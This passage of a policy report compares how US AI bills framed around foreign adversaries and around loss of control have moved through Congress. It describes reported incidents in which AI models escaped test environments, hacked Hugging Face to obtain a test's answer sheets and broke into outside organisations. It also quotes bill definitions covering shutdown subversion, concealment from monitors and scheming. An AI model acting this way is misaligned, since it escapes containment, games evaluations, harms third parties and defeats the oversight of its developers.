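# Foreign-adversary and loss-of-control framings in AI legislation

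## Two accounts of AI danger, and what it means for a bill to pass

Lawmakers who want to regulate artificial intelligence describe two main dangers. One is that a hostile state or group could get hold of AI and use it against their country. The other is that AI systems could escape the control of the companies that built them. Legislators in the US Congress, the American states, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China have addressed both, sometimes in a single text.

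Observers often say that bills advance more easily under the foreign-adversary framing than under the loss-of-control framing. On this view, a bill to keep American chips from China gets sponsors from both parties and a quick vote, while a bill about an American company losing control of its own model stays in committee. If that is right, it matters for the oversight of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because a law against selling chips to China need not regulate how an American company trains or tests its models. Scholars of international relations study such cases as securitization, the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a threat to survival that justifies unusual measures. But nearly all bills fail, whatever their subject, so testing the observation requires clear definitions and a measure of success.

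### The terms

Framing is the choice of what a bill or speaker presents as the danger, who causes it and who should act. Representative Bill Huizenga used a foreign-adversary framing in January 2026 when he asked the House whether it wanted adversaries to "weaponize American technology", according to *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Record's transcript of that day's debate.

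Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system. For example, a criminal gang might have a model search hospital software for flaws, then use those flaws to break in.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside its developer's control and nobody can readily stop or correct it. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed a case close to this in July 2026, in which its models escaped the closed environment meant to hold them and broke into another company's systems without human direction.

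Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* describes an example from the same incident, in which the models were taking a test of their hacking ability and attacked the AI company Hugging Face to get the answer sheets. The models pursued the answers, while the testers presumably wanted to measure their skill.

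Misalignment can cause loss of control, but each can occur without the other. An operator may notice within a minute that a model is pursuing the wrong goal and switch it off. A self-copying program may do exactly what its author wanted and still be impossible to shut down.

### Keeping AI from adversaries, and stopping hostile use

"Foreign-adversary misuse" sounds like one subject, but laws under that heading do two quite different jobs.

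Denial measures keep chips, models or computing power from a foreign state. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists many examples pending in Congress. The RESTRICT Act would ban most sales of the most advanced AI chips to countries of concern. The MATCH Act would do much the same for some chipmaking machines. These measures apply at the point of sale or export, and the Commerce Department could enforce them without examining an American model.

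Rules against hostile use target the cyberattack or weapon itself, whoever attempts it and wherever they got the model. Such a rule might require a developer to test whether its model helps a novice make a pathogen, or to report attempts to use it that way. The AI Incident Reporting Act, also in Steptoe's tracker, tends toward this approach. The Commerce Secretary would identify models that could pose significant national security and public health risks, and their developers would have to report certain activity within seven days.

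A regulator enforcing rules of this sort needs information about the developer's internal work, much as a regulator worried about loss of control would. So a run of successful chip bills would show only that Congress is willing to deny technology to China, and would be poor evidence that it is ready to make American developers guard against misuse.

### How a bill moves through Congress

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), from Congress's own nonpartisan research office, sets out the usual stages:

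- **Introduced.** A member submits the bill, and it goes to the committee that handles its subject. The committee's chair decides whether anything further happens.
- **Reported.** The committee debates and amends the text at a meeting called a markup, then votes to send it to the full chamber.
- **Passed by one chamber.** Party leaders largely control which bills reach the House floor. The Senate needs either a vote to take a bill up or the consent of every senator.
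- **Enacted.** Both chambers agree to identical text and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto.

A bill that has not finished this course when the two-year Congress ends lapses, and its supporters have to start again.

Most bills that reach the House floor get there under a procedure called suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires the support of two-thirds of the members voting. Leaders generally use it for less controversial bills. It accounted for 66% of the bills and resolutions that received floor action in the 118th Congress (2023–2024), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules* for that Congress. According to the edition for the previous Congress, the House adopted nearly every suspension motion, after an average of under 11 minutes of debate, but the Senate went on to pass only 175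 of the 607 House bills that had started this way, or 29%. Passage under suspension is therefore good evidence that few House members object to a bill, but much weaker evidence that it will become law.

Passing a bill is harder in the Senate because no rule lets a simple majority end debate on it. Opponents can keep talking, or threaten to, until three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 senators, votes to limit debate. Senators often avoid this slow process by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block.

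Supporters can also avoid a separate fight over a measure by attaching it to a must-pass bill, one that Congress expects to enact every year. For AI this is mainly the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). A senator who dislikes the measure and cannot remove it must then either accept it or oppose the whole defence bill. This route is often used. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) notes that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind today's chip controls, became law as part of the defence bill for fiscal 2019.

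### How many bills become law

Very few bills become law. In the 118th Congress, members introduced 16,202 bills and 352 joint resolutions, which can become law in the same way. Of those 16,554 measures, 274 became law, or about 1.7%. These totals come from the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) for the first year and its *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026) for the second.

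The same tables show that House members introduced 10,556 bills over the two years. Committees reported 831 of them, about 8%, and the House passed 660, about 6%. "Introduced, no further action" is therefore the usual outcome for a bill on any subject, and is almost no evidence of how Congress regards the danger in question. A claim that one framing does better than another must rest on a difference between the two groups of bills at the same stage, with similar time to reach it.

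AI bills have fared no better than other bills so far. Steptoe tracked a selection of them up to 3 August 2026, and only one, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, had become law in the current Congress. That act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, and it concerns neither foreign adversaries nor loss of control.

Counts like these miss measures that pass as part of other bills. GovTrack, a website that follows Congress, treats a bill as enacted through other legislation when at least about a third of its provisions appear in enacted laws, according to Free Government Information's *How a complex network of bills becomes a law*. Counting only stand-alone laws would undercount adversary measures in particular, because subjects such as export controls fit naturally into a defence bill.

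### Coding a bill

To compare bills without being swayed by their publicity, record the same three facts about each one:

1. the threat named in the operative text, meaning the provisions that would have legal force
2. the party that must comply
3. the furthest stage the bill has reached, on a stated date

The first entry depends on a bill's provisions, because a court or an agency would have to apply them. It does not depend on titles, floor speeches, press releases or findings (the passages in which Congress gives its reasons for acting), though these are all good evidence of how members promote a bill.

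The Remote Access Security Act, for example, would give the Commerce Department the power to apply export controls to cloud services. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China but do not clearly cover a Chinese company that rents the same computing power over the internet. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that the department's export-control bureau does not read its existing powers as covering cloud services. The text that the House debated applies when a "foreign person" accesses a controlled item and the Commerce Secretary finds that its use could pose a "serious risk" to American security or foreign policy. The operative provisions do not contain the words "China" or "artificial intelligence".

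In the House debate, Representative Mike Lawler, the sponsor, spoke of the Chinese Communist Party using American technology through the cloud for "malicious purposes". Representative Michael Baumgartner said that the bill defined remote access as access by persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, and cited AI systems that "evade human oversight" as one example of the danger. The text under debate contained neither the list of countries nor the example. Both match a separate Senate version, and the example appears almost word for word in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator McCormick's office. Anyone coding the House bill from its debate would therefore have attributed features of the Senate version to it.

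Judged by its text alone, the bill still treats a foreign adversary as the threat, because the controls apply when there is both a foreign user and a national security risk. The foreign customer and whoever provides the access must comply. In practice, the providers are cloud companies, many of them American. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that the House passed the bill on 12 January 2026. In June it was before the Senate Banking Committee, according to Policy Soup's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*.

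The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) treats the AI system itself as the source of danger. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include subverting a shutdown mechanism, changing safety restrictions without authorization, and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. This is wider than the ordinary meaning of loss of control, because a misaligned system would qualify even if its operator could easily stop it. Three other events also count as covered incidents: interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment by the system from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.

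The duties apply to companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. They cover only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. These companies would have to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and keep the ability to shut their systems down. The department could order a shutdown after an incident, and a company that defied the order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

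| | Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683, House-passed text) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat in operative text | A foreign person whose use of controlled technology could endanger national security | An AI system that pursues unintended goals, hides its conduct or resists shutdown |
| Who must comply | Providers of remote access and their foreign customers | Companies with large revenues from very costly AI systems |
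| Furthest stage | Passed the House (in Senate committee, June 2026) | Introduced (3 August 2026) |
| Coding | Foreign adversary, denial measure | Loss of control |

The table doesn't show that the adversary framing won, because the Kill Switch Act had had much less time to advance than Lawler's bill. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Congressman Lieu's office, so it was eleven days old at the date in the table. Lawler had introduced his bill in April 2025, and an earlier version had passed the House in 2024 before lapsing.

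### Where the coding is ambiguous

The most common difficulty is a bill whose findings name China but whose duties fall on American firms. The rule is to record the threat and the complying party in separate entries. If China appears only in the findings, the coder takes the threat from the provisions and notes the mention of China beside the coding. American compliance does not by itself make a bill a domestic safety measure, since almost every denial measure binds American sellers. The GAIN AI Act, for instance, refers to countries of concern in its operative text, but the duty falls on American exporters, who would have to certify that American buyers had priority before they could get a licence to export advanced chips to those countries.

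Some adversary bills also contain loss-of-control language. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) gives examples of uses that would justify controls, including weapons of mass destruction, automated cyberattacks, and training a model that "evades human control or oversight" by deception. The bill should therefore receive a secondary code for loss of control. Its primary code should remain foreign adversary, because the provision applies only when a "foreign person of concern" has remote access. It would not cover a California company training an identical model on identical chips.

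The wording also changed between versions of the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* of 2024 had a similar clause about evading human control. When Lawler introduced the new bill in 2025, its definition of remote access named no threat, as the text in Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act* shows. The version that passed in 2026 restored a general national security test but not the clause. Each version should therefore be coded separately, and any count should use the one that got furthest to represent the bill.

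The Kill Switch Act also covers some risks other than loss of control. Companies would need to be able to suspend accounts that posed a risk of breaking the law, which is a safeguard against misuse, and a human saboteur could interfere with a shutdown instruction as well as a machine could. Loss of control remains the primary code because most of the covered incidents concern what the system itself does. It is harder to say how the bill would treat the Hugging Face attack, because its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "structured testing". OpenAI's models were taking a test when they attacked, but they had already left the environment built to contain them, and the bill has no provision for that situation.

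## How bills against foreign adversaries move through Congress

A bill to keep American AI technology from China can pass the House almost unanimously and still not become law, because the Senate takes up few House bills. Sponsors have therefore tried to attach their measures to the annual defence bill. In 2025, negotiators removed one chip-control measure from it at the last stage. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had reportedly agreed to include three such measures.

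### From the China committee to the House floor

The campaign for such a bill often starts in the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, created in 2023. The committee can investigate companies, question witnesses and publish reports. It cannot send a bill to the floor, so its members introduce their proposals as ordinary bills and need another committee to take them up.

In the House, export controls fall to the Foreign Affairs Committee. The two committees sometimes work together. On 1 December 2026 they jointly interviewed Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). In the Senate, the Banking Committee handles export controls.

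Most bills die in committee, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Representative Lawler's Remote Access Security Act 51–0. Representative Huizenga, who chairs one of the committee's subcommittees, held a hearing on loopholes in export controls in November 2025. On the floor, Lawler thanked Speaker Mike Johnson, Majority Leader Steve Scalise and the committee's chairman for moving the bill, according to the Congressional Record.

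### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers exports, re-exports (sending an American item from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. Each involves moving an item or handing it over. When a customer rents chips over the internet, the chips stay in the data centre, which still owns them, so none of the three categories clearly fits.

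Lawler's bill would add remote access to the activities the government can control. Under the bill's definition, a foreign user must reach the item through a network from a different location, and the Commerce Secretary must find a serious risk.

Most of the remaining text inserts "remote access" into the existing law wherever it mentions exports, including the parts on licences, enforcement and penalties. The Commerce Department could then require a licence for a rental as it now does for a shipment. Unlicensed access would become a violation for both the customer and the company that provided it. For a wilful violation, the 2018 act allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The bill's definition covers careless as well as deliberate access, but the bill does not lower the level of intent prosecutors must prove for a conviction.

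Baumgartner gave the House the example of a Chinese firm that wants to rent a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data centre. The United States already controls the export of those chips. Under the bill, the department could require a licence if it found that the access put national security at risk.

If the Secretary never made such a finding, no remote access would be subject to control. Huizenga told the House that the bill gave every administration "authority and flexibility", while Representative Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said that it "demands that the administration act". Huizenga's description is closer to the text. The Secretary would have to inform the Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees about planned rules, including the risk they address and their likely effect on the economy, but would not need either committee's approval.

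### The debate and the vote

Nobody spoke against the bill when the House took it up under suspension of the rules on 12 January 2026. The only disagreement was about President Donald Trump. Amo complained that Trump had rescinded, without replacing, the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration regulation restricting access to American chips around the world. Amo also accused Trump of weakening controls on chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Republican speakers talked about China, and Huizenga summarized their case as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either".

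Democrats could vote for the bill as a rebuke to Trump and Republicans, and Republicans could vote for it as a measure against the CCP. Neither party had to accept the other's account of why the law was too weak. This is an advantage of the adversary framing, which is clearer from the debate than from the vote count.

At the end of the debate, the presiding officer ruled that the bill had won the necessary two-thirds on a voice vote. Lawler asked for a recorded vote anyway, and the House passed the bill 369–22, with about 94% of those voting in favor.

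The 2024 predecessor of this bill lapsed, and the bill itself was still in the Senate Banking Committee in June, so two successful House votes had not changed export law. This is fairly ordinary for bills that pass under suspension.

### The GAIN AI Act and the fiscal 2026 defence bill

Each chamber writes its own version of the defence bill, and senior members then negotiate a single text. Both chambers vote on the compromise as a whole, usually in December. A measure attached to the bill does not have to pass the Senate on its own, but negotiators can drop it without anyone having to vote against it.

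The defence bill that the Senate passed in October 2025 included the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority for chips. Nvidia opposed the measure, the White House reportedly resisted it too, and negotiators left it out of their text. That text came out on the night of Sunday 7 December, a few days late, according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions* (2025).

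Three days later the House passed the 3,086-page compromise 312–112, with 115 Democrats in favour, as Military.com reported in *$900 Billion NDAA* (2025).

The negotiators had no general objection to provisions about China. According to AAU's *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*, the same bill included the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. That act restricts American investment in Chinese companies working on AI, advanced chips and some other technologies. It limits a foreign adversary's access to American money, much as export controls limit its access to chips.

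The most likely reason for the different outcomes is that the GAIN AI Act got in the way of chip sales the president wanted to allow, while the investment limits did not affect them. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) recounts that the administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed that decision about three months later. On 8 December, the day after the defence text appeared, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China its more powerful H200.

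### Three chip bills

In 2026 supporters of tighter controls tried the same route with three bills. All three had sponsors from both parties and versions in both chambers, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

**The AI OVERWATCH Act**, the most direct of the three, would stop Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Blackwell is the generation after the H200, which the administration allows into China case by case. The bill would also give Congress more say over exports. Under the House version, which borrows from the law on arms sales, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress before licensing certain chips for export, and Congress could then vote to block the sale.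 The Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version 42–2 in January 2026.

The Remote Access Security Act would give the administration a power without requiring its use. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales by statute, so a president who favoured them could not allow them by declining to act. The second bill is therefore a much greater threat to Nvidia's business and to the president's freedom to bargain with Beijing.

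**The Chip Security Act** deals with smuggling. An exporter may sell chips lawfully to a buyer in one country, only for the buyer to ship them on to China. The bill would require advanced chips to have some means of confirming their location before export, and exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that chips had gone astray. One possible method is to time how long a chip takes to answer signals from servers in known places, since a distant chip cannot answer as fast as a near one. (The same checks could have uses in the oversight of AI developers.)

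According to some accounts, the Foreign Affairs Committee approved this bill by voice vote; according to others, the vote was 42–0. The count is probably right, because a voice vote produces no numbers to report. Both accounts could also be accurate, since a committee can take a voice vote and then a recorded one, as the full House did with Lawler's bill. Either way, there is no recorded opposition.

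**The MATCH Act** concerns chipmaking machines. China can design its own AI chips, but its factories still depend on foreign equipment, much of it from the Netherlands and Japan. The bill would press those countries to adopt restrictions like America's. If they didn't, the United States would extend its own controls to their companies' machines where it legally could. Foreign manufacturers would therefore bear much of the cost, along with American makers of similar equipment.

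### Into the fiscal 2027 defence bill

Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate, got it into the Senate's defence bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Chow reported the same week that all three bills were set to join the Senate text. The Chinese embassy objected to "inserting negative content about China" into the legislation and accused the United States of turning trade and technology into weapons.

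Provisions about foreign adversaries can get into a defence bill with very little debate. *H.R. 8800*, the House Republican Cloakroom's list of floor amendments to the House version of one such bill, includes an example from outside AI. Representative Dale Strong proposed adding the whole text of the TRUST Act, a separate bill to stop nationals of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from enlisting in the American armed forces. The House grouped his amendment with others and adopted the package by voice vote.

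By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) notes that the Senate's version had cleared the Armed Services Committee. The chip bills could still be dropped in the negotiations.

*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that the two chipmakers were already lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. The publisher, Auton AI News, is a small outlet, but the account fits what happened to the GAIN AI Act. Senator Elizabeth Warren publicly criticized Nvidia's influence. She and other Senate Democrats also pressed Trump over chip controls when China's president, Xi Jinping, visited that month, according to *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (Roll Call, 2026).

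The politics changed in November. Huang resigned over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy and returned 11 days later. Marketplace reports that the affair and Huang's later testimony revived the chip bills. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reports that many Republicans came out for tighter controls. *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the Deccan Chronicle, was more cautious on 10 November, describing the three measures as slated for "possible inclusion" in the defence bill.

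Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, could hold up the chip bills even though they were no longer going through his committee, because negotiators on a defence bill generally seek the agreement of the committees that would otherwise handle a measure. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that Scott signalled support for the bills for the first time on 3 December, the day Huang was due to testify to the committee. Faisal writes that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three and that Scott's was the final approval they needed.

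The scandal may well explain why the chip bills fared better against the chipmakers' lobbying than the GAIN AI Act had. But it can't explain how the AI OVERWATCH Act got into the Senate bill, because Banks had secured its place there four months earlier.

Neither chamber had voted on a compromise by the evening of 8 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a draft from 5:30 that afternoon, did not yet have a bill number. It refers to a joint explanatory statement, the document in which negotiators usually explain a compromise. Its nine divisions include a water projects act, a forestry act and a final one for "Other Matters", so a bill doesn't need to be closely related to defence to be included. The reported agreement to include the chip bills is a strong sign of support among congressional leaders, but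 exporters have no new duty until the text becomes law.

### The president and the chipmakers

Trump could still try to stop the three chip bills. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Marketplace that the president will have to sign "almost anything" in the defence bill because he wants more defence spending and money for the war with Iran. That is a little too strong, since Trump vetoed the defence bill for fiscal 2021. But Congress overrode that veto, which suggests that another would be a poor way to stop the chip bills.

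Putting pressure on the negotiators is easier, and it seems to have worked in 2025. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, expected more bargaining in 2026 and put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. This is an advocate's guess, made the same day that news of Scott's support came out.

The administration's position leaves some room for a deal. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act's 18-month ban applies to the newer Blackwell class, so Congress could enact it without cutting off the older chips.

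Nvidia and several officials also use the adversary framing to argue that chip exports help the United States beat China. They say that selling China somewhat older chips keeps its developers dependent on American technology, while a ban would push them towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Members of Congress who agree that China is an adversary can therefore still disagree about what the law should do, especially when it would reduce a large American company's sales.

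### Chinese models on government devices

Bans on Chinese AI in government avoid that problem almost entirely. In April 2025 the China committee published a report that called DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind a cheap and capable chatbot, a national security threat. Two months later the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat at the time, Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act with other members.

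Under the bill, a federal council that deals with security risks in government purchasing would help list AI systems from companies controlled by foreign adversaries. Federal agencies could not buy or use a listed system, with exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. A company could get its product off the list by showing that no foreign adversary controlled it.

The bill has a foreign-adversary framing, but it keeps a foreign product out of the American government rather than denying American products to other countries, as an export control would. It imposes no requirements on American developers, whose products would face less competition for federal contracts.

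Congress has already enacted a narrower ban. The fiscal 2026 defence act, which left out the GAIN AI Act, directed the Defense Department to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. This ban and the investment limits both survived negotiations in which a restriction on Nvidia's sales did not. Two cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that a measure's passage depends at least as much on who bears its cost as on whom it targets.

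The table gives the position on 8 December 2026, apart from the No Adversarial AI Act, for which it gives the date of introduction.

| Bill | Threat | Regulated party | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign users who rent controlled technology | Cloud providers and their foreign customers | Passed the House 369–22 (January 2026) |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | China and other countries of concern obtaining the most advanced chips | Chip exporters | Leaders reportedly agreed to include it in the fiscal 2027 defence bill; no vote on the compromise |
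| Chip Security Act | Smuggling of advanced chips to foreign adversaries | Chip exporters | As above |
| MATCH Act | China obtaining advanced chipmaking machines | American and foreign equipment makers | As above |
| GAIN AI Act | Countries of concern getting chips ahead of American buyers | Chip exporters | Passed the Senate inside its fiscal 2026 defence bill; negotiators removed it (December 2025) |
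| No Adversarial AI Act | AI from companies under a foreign adversary's control | Federal agencies | Introduced (June 2025); a narrower Defense Department ban became law separately |

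## How loss-of-control bills have fared in Congress

Five main proposals in Congress deal with developers losing control of their AI systems. Four are bipartisan, as the chip bills were, but by early December 2026 neither chamber had voted on any of the five.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the oldest of these proposals on 29 September 2025. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) lists seven kinds of behavior, any one of which counts as a "loss-of-control scenario". They include subverting a shutdown mechanism, changing safety constraints without authorization and pursuing goals that nobody intended. Merely departing from the operator's rules also counts, so the definition would cover a shop's chatbot that promised a refund against company policy.

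This breadth does little harm, because a loss-of-control scenario carries no penalty under the bill. The definition mainly determines what the Energy Department would test for. Within 90 days of enactment, the department would set up a programme to collect data on how likely each advanced system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". These incidents include loss of control, "scheming" (in which a system deceives the people in charge of it) and the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group turns the system into a weapon. The bill therefore gets a primary code for loss of control and a secondary one for foreign adversaries, and developers have the same duties for both risks.

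Anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join the programme and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill doesn't require any system to pass the tests, so a developer that had cooperated could release a model with alarming results, and Congress would have to decide what to do about it.

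The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent form of oversight. It would also draw up options for managing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in nearly every field. The bill mentions nationalization as one option. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### The July incident and two House bills

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had carried out the Hugging Face attack. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the news pushed lawmakers towards stricter policies, including mandatory testing before release. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, then disclosed that its models had left test environments and broken into outside organizations three times.

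Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The incident gave them a good moment to introduce the bill but was probably not why they wrote it, since the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July.

The bill's definition of loss of control resembles the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill but is more careful. For example, it lists disobeying an instruction only where critical infrastructure or something else important is at stake. The extra care makes sense because an incident under this bill could lead the Department of Homeland Security to shut down a commercial product.

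The department's order would have to be proportionate to the incident. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

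Several groups that campaign for AI safeguards supported the bill immediately, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI; MacKenzie, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*) and the Alliance for Secure AI. In August, Lieu said that Congress had to get the bill "across the finish line this year" (Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a much more comprehensive bill, in the same month. It grew out of their June draft, the Great American AI Act, which industry, civil society and labour groups had all opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists three Republican sponsors and two Democrats.

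The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes loss of control in both its definition of catastrophic risk and its list of critical safety incidents that developers would have to report. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model might do so by helping someone make a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by "evading control of such developer or a user". The list of reportable incidents includes "loss of control of such model", but the bill does not define that phrase, set a minimum level of harm for it or make an exception for tests. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack under this bill, whereas the Kill Switch Act leaves that uncertain.

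A developer's duties would grow with its size, as Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

- Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on its capabilities and risks when releasing it.
- Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, with revenue above $50 million, would also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year.
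- Developers that had spent at least $10 billion, with revenue above $5 billion, would also pay a licensed independent organization to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

If the independent organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

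The FRONTIER Act might appeal to developers because no federal official other than the Secretary could restrict a model on those grounds. According to Politico, the White House had recently imposed abrupt restrictions on new OpenAI and Anthropic models over possible security risks. Under the bill, a developer facing such restrictions could demand a hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The bill lost support because it would also override some state AI safety laws.

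### The September warnings

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was resigning from Anthropic, said that the people developing AI sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Other current and former staff at Anthropic and OpenAI also made their fears public, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

OpenAI was lobbying for a law, though the industry as a whole may still have preferred none. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes a company post that called for mandatory national safety requirements and an email urging congressional offices to "act now".

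Congressional staff and lobbyists had the most hope for a Senate bill that Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were drafting. Nobody outside the talks had officially seen it. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, quoted sources who called the bill the only viable option before 2027.

The draft would create a duty of care requiring companies to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their most advanced models. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) attributes these terms to aides and others who spoke to Reuters. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the senators were considering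 whether to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

Without a text, it is unclear whether this was a loss-of-control bill. Klobuchar spoke broadly of "the risks posed by AI systems", while Cruz said the legislation would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". By Cruz's description, it might have been mainly about misuse, in which case the proposal with the best prospects after Coxon's warning would have largely omitted the subject of that warning.

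Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, went much further by proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence. They announced the proposal on 3 September and unveiled the legislation on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, gives two alternative definitions of the banned technology. One covers systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The other covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second definition sets a lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because matching human performance is enough.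 On the day of the bill's first announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, which its president said might already qualify as artificial general intelligence, or AI that roughly equals human reasoning. The ban might therefore have covered a product already on the market.

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would have to submit plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar also wanted the United States to use export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad, so their bill would apply a tool from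 the adversary bills to the risk of losing control of AI.

The table compares the five proposals. Each status is the latest that the bill records and press reports cited here establish.

| Proposal | Who would enforce it | Sponsors or authors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Energy Department | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | In Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025 |
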